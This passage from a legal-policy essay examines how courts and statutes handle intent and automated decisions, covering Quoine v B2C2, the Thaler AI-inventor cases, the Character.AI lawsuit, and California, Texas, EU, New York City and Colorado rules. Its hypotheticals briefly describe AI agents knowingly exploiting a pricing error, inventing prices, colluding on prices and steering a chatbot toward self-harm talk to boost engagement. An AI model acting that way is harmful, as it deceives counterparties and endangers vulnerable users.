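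Operators are harder to identify too. A developer trains the model, another company builds an agent on it, a customer gives the agent instructions, and the agent may start further agents. Legislators could copy Britain and require one company to register as responsible for each deployment and list the tasks and conditions it has approved. An inspector could then treat anything the agent did outside those limits as a breach, without asking whether the agent understood them. This rule would not cover a developer testing an unreleased model that nobody has registered.

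## Intent, knowledge and invention in court cases about machines

Legislators can define autonomy by the task, but judges often have to apply older rules that assume a mind was involved. A contract may depend on what a trader knew, or a patent on what an inventor conceived. If a machine did the work, the court must find a human whose mental state is relevant or decide the case on other grounds. Some recent statutes instead change what the parties have to prove.

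### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how judges can look for knowledge when only programs were trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made about 98% of the trades that kept its market supplied with buyers and sellers. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. It could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing orders to exchange bitcoin for ether. Over the next six days, the exchange's list of orders shrank.

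Quoine's platform then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally worked out its prices from other people's orders. When there were too few orders, the software used a fallback price that its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. The fallback was 10 bitcoin per ether, while the market price was about 0.04.

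B2C2 received about 3,092 BTC in 13 trades, for ether worth about 12 BTC. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side only should have known, a court can set the contract aside, but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. The leading case involved shoppers who saw laser printers listed online at S$66 instead of S$3,854 and ordered more than a thousand of them.

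Those shoppers could read the price, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the 13 trades until after the programs had made them. If a court considered only what people knew at the time of the trade, a company that traded by software could keep the profit from any mistake, however obvious.

The majority therefore considered what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic: it always produced the same output from the same input, and it did only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The court could therefore find out why it asked for 10 BTC by asking why Boonen had chosen that number. The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. Knowledge that anyone running the software gained later, up to the moment of the trade, would also have counted.

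Boonen set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running when orders ran out, and lowered it from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he had not thought in any detail about how a trade at that price might happen. The morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", which the majority thought inconsistent with a plan to exploit such a breakdown. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

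The majority also rejected part of the defence for a simpler reason. The customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract, so the contract could not be void for mistake whatever Boonen knew. The test of the programmer's knowledge is therefore a little less authoritative than it seems.

### The dissenting judge's imaginary trader

Jonathan Mance, the only judge to dissent, thought the majority had set an almost impossible test by requiring Quoine to show that Boonen believed in advance that every trade at 10 BTC would be a mistake. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of these particular trades. That question was easy to answer, since B2C2's own email had called the event a breakdown.

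This test puts an imaginary person in the machine's place, as does the "if committed by a human" clause in the frontier-model laws. The majority considered this substitution artificial because both sides had chosen to trade using computer programs and neither had bargained for a right to review the results.

The majority's concern about certainty is reasonable, because a trader who buys bitcoin at noon and sells it at one o'clock needs to know that the first contract will hold. But Mance would have cancelled a trade only if the error was obvious and nobody else would suffer, and would have protected any innocent buyer to whom B2C2 had resold the bitcoin. That seems fairer for a price 250 times too high. The majority's approach would look better if a price was only twice the usual one, because traders could argue for months about what a reasonable person would have noticed.

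### If no programmer foresaw it

The trial judge in the case expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The article *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses this problem for systems that run without human involvement and can give different outputs for the same input.

The main difficulty with a language model is that nobody wrote the rules it follows. An engineer can make it close to deterministic by setting it to choose its most likely next word every time, but removing that randomness doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. The majority described a deterministic program as one that gives the same output for the same input, and also as one that can't develop its own responses. A language model can fit the first description without fitting the second, which is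 the one that justified looking at Boonen's mind.

Suppose a supplier's website loses a decimal place and offers sodas for 1.35 cents each instead of $1.35. The buyer's software immediately orders 10,000.

| What happened at the buyer | Majority's test | Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer wrote a rule to accept any price under 10 cents, expecting only mistaken sellers to offer one | Contract fails | Contract fails |
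| A programmer wrote a rule to accept any price under $1.35 and never thought about typing errors | Contract stands | Contract fails |
| An AI agent wrote in its reasoning that the price was probably an error, then ordered quickly | Unclear, since no person knew and the test was for deterministic programs | Contract fails |
| A manager read that reasoning before the order and let the agent continue | Contract fails | Contract fails |

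The third row is difficult because the best evidence that anyone noticed the mistake is the agent's own reasoning, while the majority's test is whether a human noticed. A court could extend the test by using O'Keefe and colleagues' rule of thumb that an agent knows whatever is in the text it received, and then treating the agent's knowledge as the buyer's. It could also ask whether the buyer had learned from earlier orders that its agent exploited typing errors, and had kept using it. The majority's words about "the person running the algorithm" would support this second approach, but it wouldn't cover the first order in which the agent exploited an error.

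Mance's test gives the same answer in all four rows because it doesn't depend on how the software works. It is therefore likely to last longer as AI changes. But it helps only with mistakes obvious to a person, and an agent may exploit an error in a 300-page contract that no reasonable trader would spot.

### An inventor must be a person

In the Singapore case, everyone accepted that the relevant knowledge had to be some human's. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, has instead asked courts in several countries to recognise a machine as an inventor or author.

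Thaler applied for two US patents and named DABUS, an AI system, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, upheld the rejection of both applications because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a natural person. According to an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, the judges relied partly on the pronouns "himself" and "herself" in the Act's section on inventors' oaths.

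The same section requires inventors to declare that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. Thaler had submitted this declaration on DABUS's behalf. The judges did "not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs", and observed only that nothing in the evidence showed that one can. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) lists machine belief among the questions the case left open.

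Most other courts have reached the same result. Australia's Federal Court accepted an AI inventor in 2021 but reversed itself on appeal in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's applications in 2023. South Africa granted a DABUS patent, but its patent office mostly checks that the paperwork is in order.

Thaler's copyright case concerned a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". The application named another of Thaler's systems, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Act doesn't define "author", so the judges examined how its other provisions treat authors. Under those provisions, authors can own property, and copyright lasts for their lifetime plus 70 years. Authors also have heirs, signatures, nationalities and intentions,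 while the Act treats machines as tools.

The point about intentions comes from the rule on joint works, whose authors must intend to merge their contributions. The judges remarked that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything". They cited no evidence for this and apparently thought it obvious.

However, they didn't rest the decision on that remark. They said none of the seven signs was necessary for authorship, and gave the example of married women in the 19th century, who could be authors even when they could not legally own property. Even if philosophers agreed that some machines have intentions, the other six signs would remain and the result would presumably be the same. The judges left questions about more advanced machines, such as the android Data from *Star Trek*, to Congress and the Copyright Office. The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, without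 comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

"Human" is an unusually good trigger because a clerk can check whether the applicant has named a human, and no discovery about machine minds will change the answer. But the trigger is this easy to apply only when the applicant says that a machine did everything, as Thaler did. The court declined to consider how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. The Copyright Office has already refused to register the AI-generated images in a comic book that had a human author.

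### Forming an idea "in the mind of the inventor"

Patent law makes the question of human contribution harder because it defines invention as a mental act. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) uses the courts' long-standing test of conception. Conception means forming "in the mind of the inventor" a definite idea of the complete, working invention. A general goal or research plan isn't enough. The idea must be clear enough for someone with ordinary skill to build the invention without extensive research.

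The guidance replaced a 2024 version that used the test for joint inventors, which asks whether each person made a significant contribution. The USPTO now thinks that test makes no sense for one human and an AI system, because an AI system is not a person and can't be a joint inventor. It compares AI to laboratory equipment, which may "provide services and generate ideas", but the human must still have conceived the invention.

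Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The system replies with a structure no one has seen before, and the chemist reads and understands it, then applies for a patent. The chemist started with only a goal and got a definite idea of the complete molecule by reading the reply.

If a colleague had designed the molecule, the colleague would be the inventor. An AI system can't be an inventor, so either the chemist is the inventor or there isn't one. The guidance doesn't clearly settle which. Its comparison of AI systems with laboratory equipment supports naming the chemist as inventor, but its rule that a general goal doesn't count as conception suggests that nobody conceived the molecule.

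Examiners will seldom have to decide whether a chemist who used an AI system really invented a molecule, because the USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. The question is more likely to come up years later, when a competitor accused of copying the molecule tries to invalidate the patent. The competitor's lawyers would ask for the log of the chemist's conversation with the AI system, which would show who suggested what. Courts usually get weaker evidence about where an idea came from. A company that expects this might tell its chemists to delete their logs, or to write down a guess at the structure before asking the AI system.

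The mental-state term in patent law has worked for over a century because inventors had to think of an invention before they could describe it. If AI systems often produce complete inventions, patents will depend on the difference between thinking of an invention and understanding it, a distinction courts seldom had to draw in the old cases. Congress could avoid this by granting patents to whoever arranged and paid for the research, but that would reward spending instead of ideas.

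### A chatbot's design on trial

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as the company's founders and Google.

Garcia's product claims avoided the problems about machine minds that would have arisen if she had claimed that the chatbot deliberately encouraged the boy. A plaintiff claiming a design defect has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Garcia alleged, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. A jury could decide whether a safer design was possible, and whether it would have prevented the harm, without considering what the chatbot wanted or whether anyone at the company wanted to hurt a child.

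But design-defect law covers products. According to Gervais and Nay, courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, so injured people had to trace the harm to a particular human error. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed Garcia's product claims to proceed only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She dismissed a separate claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires intentional or reckless conduct.

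An app's design will be hard to separate from its expression. A missing age check is clearly design. A character that tells a lonely teenager it loves him is expressing something, but only because engineers trained it to behave like a companion. The distinction matters because the company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage that the output was speech. If a higher court did, it might require proof of somebody's mental state, as the Supreme Court did for threats in *Counterman*.

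No higher court ruled on the issue in this case. Conway refused in July 2025 to send it to an appeals court early, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of what Garcia could try to prove. Other judges don't have to follow it, and no jury decided whether the design caused the boy's death.

Gervais and Nay, who regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, present the Garcia case as a proof of concept. The case seems to support Ayres and Balkin at least as well. Its design claims didn't attribute intent to anyone, and worked the way Ayres and Balkin recommend when they compare a defamatory chatbot to a badly designed product.

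### An excuse that California has banned

AB 316, a section of California's Civil Code, has been in force since January 2026. Under this law, if someone claims that AI harmed them, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won by blaming the AI system itself. The best-known attempt was by Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterward. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

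TechNet, a technology trade group, told legislators that the bill would impose strict liability and exclude evidence about foreseeability and users' errors. The final text lets defendants present any defence other than the one it bars, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. According to *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, amendments in the Senate removed the opposition and the legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

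The guarantee about foreseeability considerably weakens the bill's restriction on defences. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analysed an earlier version without the guarantee, and quoted another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Under the final text, a company can't argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Much of the same evidence would support both arguments.

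AB 316 also doesn't supply a missing mental state. Suppose the soda supplier sues in California over the false $1.00 quote. To prove deceit, it must show that someone wilfully deceived it, intending to make it change its position. The buyer can reply that nobody there knew about the quote. AB 316 doesn't ban that reply, because it disputes whether the supplier has proved its case, and the Senate committee emphasised that plaintiffs must still prove every element. The Assembly committee asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud and defamation, apply when an AI is the source of the harm, a question AB 316 leaves to the courts.

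The supplier would do better to sue for negligence, if the court accepts that the buyer owed it a duty of care. The buyer couldn't argue that the agent's independence broke the link between the buyer's carelessness and the loss. It could still argue that the lie was unforeseeable, although published tests in which agents invent prices weaken that defence.

The Children's Advocacy Institute compares the law to dog-bite cases, where a negligent owner can't blame the dog. California is stricter than that with dog owners, who are generally liable for a bite even if they were careful and the dog had never bitten anyone. To treat AI the same way, legislators would have had to adopt the strict liability that TechNet feared.

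### When competitors share a pricing program

Antitrust law also uses a mental-state term, "agreement". US law forbids competitors to agree on prices, and the Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "meeting of minds". Competitors who charge the same high price do not break this rule if each chose the price separately.

Shared software makes it difficult to tell whether landlords have agreed to follow a program's recommendations or are just taking the same advice. Five landlords in one city might send their rental data to the same software company, whose program recommends a rent for every flat. Their rents could rise together even if the landlords never spoke to one another. Tenants have sued over such a program, made by the company RealPage, and the Assembly committee cites the case as one where plaintiffs blamed the humans who used the tool. Tenants in such a case have to persuade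 a court that the landlords agreed to follow the program.

California's AB 325, also in force since January 2026, makes three changes to the law on "common pricing algorithms". The term covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices.

- Using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement is illegal.
- Using or distributing one is also illegal for anyone who coerces another person into adopting the price it recommends.
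- A plaintiff's initial complaint only has to make an agreement plausible. It doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

The ban on joining an agreement adds little, because price-fixing was already illegal with or without software. The ban on coercion is more original, because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that competitors agreed. If the software company threatened to cut off landlords who ignored its recommendations, tenants could base their claim on that threat. The ban would not cover landlords who follow the recommendations willingly, even though their tenants would pay the same rent.

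The change to complaints may matter most in practice. Plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of an agreement before the court orders the defendants to hand over documents, and under the federal rule many cases end before that. With the documents, tenants could see how often landlords accepted the recommended rent and whether the program discouraged them from lowering it. But the landlords may have been innocent, and they will now face more cases that are expensive to defend.

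AB 325 wouldn't cover two companies that each run their own pricing agent. Each agent might learn that the other matches every price cut, and so stop cutting prices. Customers would pay more, but the companies would share no algorithm, coerce no one and make no agreement. Legislators who want to prevent this would need a trigger based on effects, such as prices far above cost, and would then have to specify what price an honest company should have charged.

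### Why Texas asks for intent

An early draft of Texas's AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The version that passed in 2025, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, instead has several bans that depend on intent. It took effect in January 2026.

| Harm | What the state must show about the developer or deployer |
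|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | It developed or deployed the system in a way that "intentionally aims" to do this |
| Unlawful discrimination | It intended to discriminate, and unequal results alone don't prove that |
| Violating constitutional rights | This was its "sole intent" |
| Producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | This was its "sole intent" |

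On facts like those in Garcia's case, a company would probably not violate the ban on encouraging self-harm. The attorney general would have to show that the company aimed to cause self-harm, and a company that wants children to keep using its app has no reason to want them to die. "Sole intent" is even narrower because, read literally, it excludes a developer who built a tool to make illegal deepfakes and also wanted to make money.

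The best argument for an intent requirement is that a ban based on capability would cover nearly all general-purpose image models, since almost any capable model could produce an illegal picture if someone removed its safeguards. An intent requirement lets the law distinguish a model that architects and advertisers use from an app that someone built to make fake nudes from photographs of classmates.

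Fairness is another reason to require intent. A small company might sell a hiring tool that rejects older applicants more often because of an unnoticed pattern in its data. The company should fix the tool and perhaps compensate the applicants, but a fine of up to $200,000 suggests that it did something worse than overlook a pattern. An intent requirement also makes liability more predictable for honest developers, because they know what they were trying to build even if they can't know everything their model will do after release.

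Texas also gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including attempts to make the system misbehave. Under recklessness rules, thorough testing can make a developer easier to convict, and this defence reduces that risk.

The main objection to requiring intent is that it is hard to prove. Few companies write down that they want to discriminate. In an ordinary fraud case, a prosecutor can infer intent from the money the defendant made by lying, but a biased hiring tool may earn its owner nothing extra. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and known limitations, which helps, but such documents are more likely to show that a company was careless than that it intended harm.

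Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first notify the company and give it 60 days to correct a violation. The notice could help prove knowledge, since a company that then leaves its tool unchanged can't claim it didn't know. But knowing about a result isn't the same as aiming at it. Texas criminal law defines acting intentionally as having a "conscious objective or desire" to cause the result, and a court might borrow that definition. A company that ignored the notice because repairs were expensive could then truthfully say that it never wanted to discriminate.

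The intent requirement is less harmful in this Act than it would be in a law on compensation, because the fines go to the state and injured people can still bring ordinary negligence or product claims, as Garcia did in Florida. But the ban may become weaker over time, because the intent requirement depends on humans making the relevant choices. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to redesign its chatbot so that teenagers use it for longer. The agent finds that conversations about self-harm hold their attention and adjusts the chatbot to have more of them. No person intended that result, so the ban might not apply, even though an employee who made the same change and understood its effect probably would have broken the law.

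Texas could deal with this by adding a smaller penalty for failing to correct a harmful system within 60 days of a notice, while still requiring intent for its largest fines. To prove that failure, the attorney general would need the date of the notice and a test of the system on day 61.

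## Rules that apply when a machine "decides", and how they were enforced

Under the Texas Act, the attorney general can fine the owner of a biased hiring tool only by showing what the owner intended. Other laws depend on how the employer reached its decision, and impose duties when a machine "decides" or does enough of the deciding. These laws define a machine's decision by how little a human contributed, so an investigator mostly has to examine what the human did.

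Suppose an employer's software scores 100 applications for a job and recommends an interview or a rejection for each. A recruiter goes through the list, approves 98 recommendations and changes two. Whether the software made those decisions depends on the legal test.

| Test | Where it appears | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| "Solely" automated | EU data protection law | No person has a real influence on the outcome |
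| Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | California's privacy regulations | The business uses the output without a qualified person analysing it |
| "Substantially assist or replace" discretion | New York City's hiring law | The output outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions |
| "Primarily relies" | California's SB 947, on dismissals and discipline | The output is the main basis for the decision |
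| "Materially influence" | Colorado's law, from January 2027 | The output plays a meaningful role |
| "Assist" | An early version of SB 947 | The output helps someone decide |

"Assist" covers far more software than "solely" and leaves employers fewer ways to avoid the rule. It also covers trivial help, such as a spreadsheet that adds up test scores.

### Article 22 and the symbolic reviewer

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract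 or consent, a person it rejects can demand that a human step in and can contest the result.

European data protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which a company could avoid the rule by having someone approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them. Their guidelines say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a company can't escape the rule by fabricating human involvement.

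Dutch judges decided what counts as real human involvement after Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Both courts judged the same review process, so the drivers' rights depended largely on how much proof of a real review the judges demanded from Uber.

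### When a credit score is a decision

The EU's Court of Justice widened the test in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information, saying the details were a trade secret. It also argued that it had not decided anything, because the bank chose whether to lend.

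The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it.

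The ruling brings "solely" closer to "primarily relies", because a company can no longer avoid Article 22 just by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the letter. But the Court set no percentage for "strongly". The recruiter's 98 approvals look like strong reliance, but the German court's finding was about refusals, so the overall figure can mislead. The approval rate is 98% whether the recruiter overruled two of the software's 80 recommended rejections or two of only four. SCHUFA is a much better precedent for the applicants in the first case, where the recruiter followed 78 of the 80 rejections, than in the second, where the recruiter overturned half.

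### Later rulings and proposed changes

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied SCHUFA later that month to a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had reasoned that the program decided nothing because employment advisers made the final decision. The higher court held that this was not enough, and that it mattered how strongly the advisers' decisions depended on the estimate.

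In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the process had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling makes Article 22 more useful to rejected applicants, but they still have to establish that a machine made the decision.

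In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The proposal would frame the article as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, instead of a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree before the change becomes law. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would do more to change what companies may automate than to settle which decisions count as automated.

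Britain has already changed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and lets companies automate most decisions if they provide safeguards. The definition makes the regulators' earlier interpretation explicit, but a tribunal will still have to decide whether a recruiter who spends six seconds on each application is meaningfully involved.

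### New York City lets employers weigh their own software

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when they screen applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then gave the phrase a precise meaning. The tool counts if the employer does any of these things:

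- It relies on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

This is a functional definition, but only an inspector with full access to the employer's hiring process could apply it. The same software is covered at a company that gives its score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not at a company that gives the score and a single interview 50% each, because there the score doesn't outweigh the interview. The first company might also split the score into "skills" and "fit" at 20% each and argue that neither outweighs an interview. Applicants can't see these percentages, which may not match what recruiters actually do.

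*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether the law covers them as "unfettered". That is a little too strong, since the city could dispute an employer's judgment, though it would first have to know that the employer used such a tool.

### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job applicant might, for the audits and notices that the law requires. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers publishing both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are less informative about restaurants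 or warehouses.

The study does not show that 95% of these employers broke the law. Among the 391 employers, 124 had no job open in New York City at the time. Others may not have used such a tool, or may have emailed their notices after people applied. An employer could also have decided that its software fell outside the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it.

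One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its software was not covered. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. If it did stop, the law changed its behaviour without producing an audit for researchers to count.

The published audits also probably show better results than the unpublished ones. They report an "impact ratio", which compares how often the tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't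 publish it.

Those clients may have been sensible to withhold their results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so publishing a bad result is legal, but rejected applicants could use it as evidence in a discrimination case. Withholding it risks a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a year of withholding could cost about $547,500 if the city detected it.

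More audit reports have been published since then. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports by November 2024, but nobody knows how many should have been published.

### The state audits the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

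The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Even with a working hotline, few applicants would know that software had rejected them, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

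The city had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, including some involving the auditors' independence and the data they used. The city did not agree that violations were widespread. The more serious weakness is that all 32 companies were chosen because they had published an audit. An employer that used the same software but decided the law did not apply and published nothing would never have come up for review.

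According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on these audits, the city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about. Demonstrations only help with employers the city has already identified, so null compliance remains.

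The city may become stricter anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement in general and reports that the department has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

### California's privacy rules and Colorado's second attempt

California's privacy regulator took a narrower approach than New York City. The California regulations on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates it, but the regulator dropped that wording. Businesses that use covered technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until January 2027 to start giving people notice, access to information about the decision and, with exceptions, a way to opt out.

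The regulations define "substantially replace" as using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An inspector can check the reviewer's training records and job description for knowledge and authority. The inspector doesn't have to determine whether the software thinks, but does have to determine whether the reviewer analysed its output, which is much harder to check because analysis happens in the reviewer's head.

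Colorado has moved in the opposite direction, combining a broad test with lighter duties. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" consequential decisions about people (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The National Law Review interprets "materially influence" as playing a meaningful role.

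Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Companies must instead notify people about the technology and tell them more after an adverse decision. The law also provides for record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it. By the same date, the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosures.

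This is a reasonable trade. Telling an applicant that software influenced the result costs little, so covering a few employers whose software hardly mattered does limited harm. An annual audit by an outside firm costs far more, so employers have a stronger reason to argue that the law doesn't cover them.

### SB 947 and the dismissed worker

Newsom vetoed a California bill on automated dismissals in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that he signed a revised bill, SB 947, on September 30, 2026, over the objections of the California Chamber of Commerce, which cited compliance costs and penalties. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027.

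The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey and colleagues say no other US state has such a ban. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker in writing what happened. The law doesn't define "primarily" or cover hiring.

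Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026) analysed a version in April that applied some duties even when a system only assisted with a decision, and that required an independent investigation. By June, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), the trigger had become "primarily relies", but the investigation requirement remained. The final law lets the reviewer corroborate the output using the same data that produced it.

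That last change could make the review nearly worthless in some cases. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a worker for 40 missed scans that were actually caused by a broken scanner. A manager opens the scanner log, sees 40 missed scans and confirms the recommendation. The manager has verified the count but hasn't checked whether the worker did anything wrong. Someone who interviewed the worker would probably have learned about the broken scanner, but the law makes interviews optional.

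Under SB 947, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must show that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. New York City's law has no such provision, so an employer there benefits from staying silent. In California, an employer with no records of its review would struggle to show either, which is fair because only the employer could have kept them.

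The incentive is still modest. The penalty is $500 per violation, and only the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case, since legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages.

### Two recruiters who approve the same 98

Two recruiters could approve the same 98 of the software's 100 recommendations and change the other two. One spends five minutes reading each application and mostly agrees with the software. The other goes through the whole list in ten minutes and changes two recommendations after noticing familiar names.

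| Test | Recruiter who reads every application | Recruiter who clicks through the list |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated (EU) | Probably not covered, but arguable after SCHUFA | Probably covered |
| Replaces human decision-making (California privacy rules) | Not covered, if trained and free to disagree | Covered |
| Substantially assists or replaces (New York City) | Covered only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Covered, because almost nothing else counted |
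| Primarily relies (SB 947, if these were dismissals) | Covered if the score was the main basis, but the reading probably satisfies the duty | Covered, and probably a breach |
| Materially influences (Colorado) | Probably covered | Covered |
| Assists (early SB 947, if these were dismissals) | Covered | Covered |

The tests based on real human involvement treat the recruiters differently, which is fair to the careful one. But the employer's records might show both as trained recruiters who had authority to disagree and did so twice. Colorado's test would probably cover either recruiter, so it needs much less evidence about them. It also gives the employer no reward for hiring the careful one.

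### How often people overrule the software

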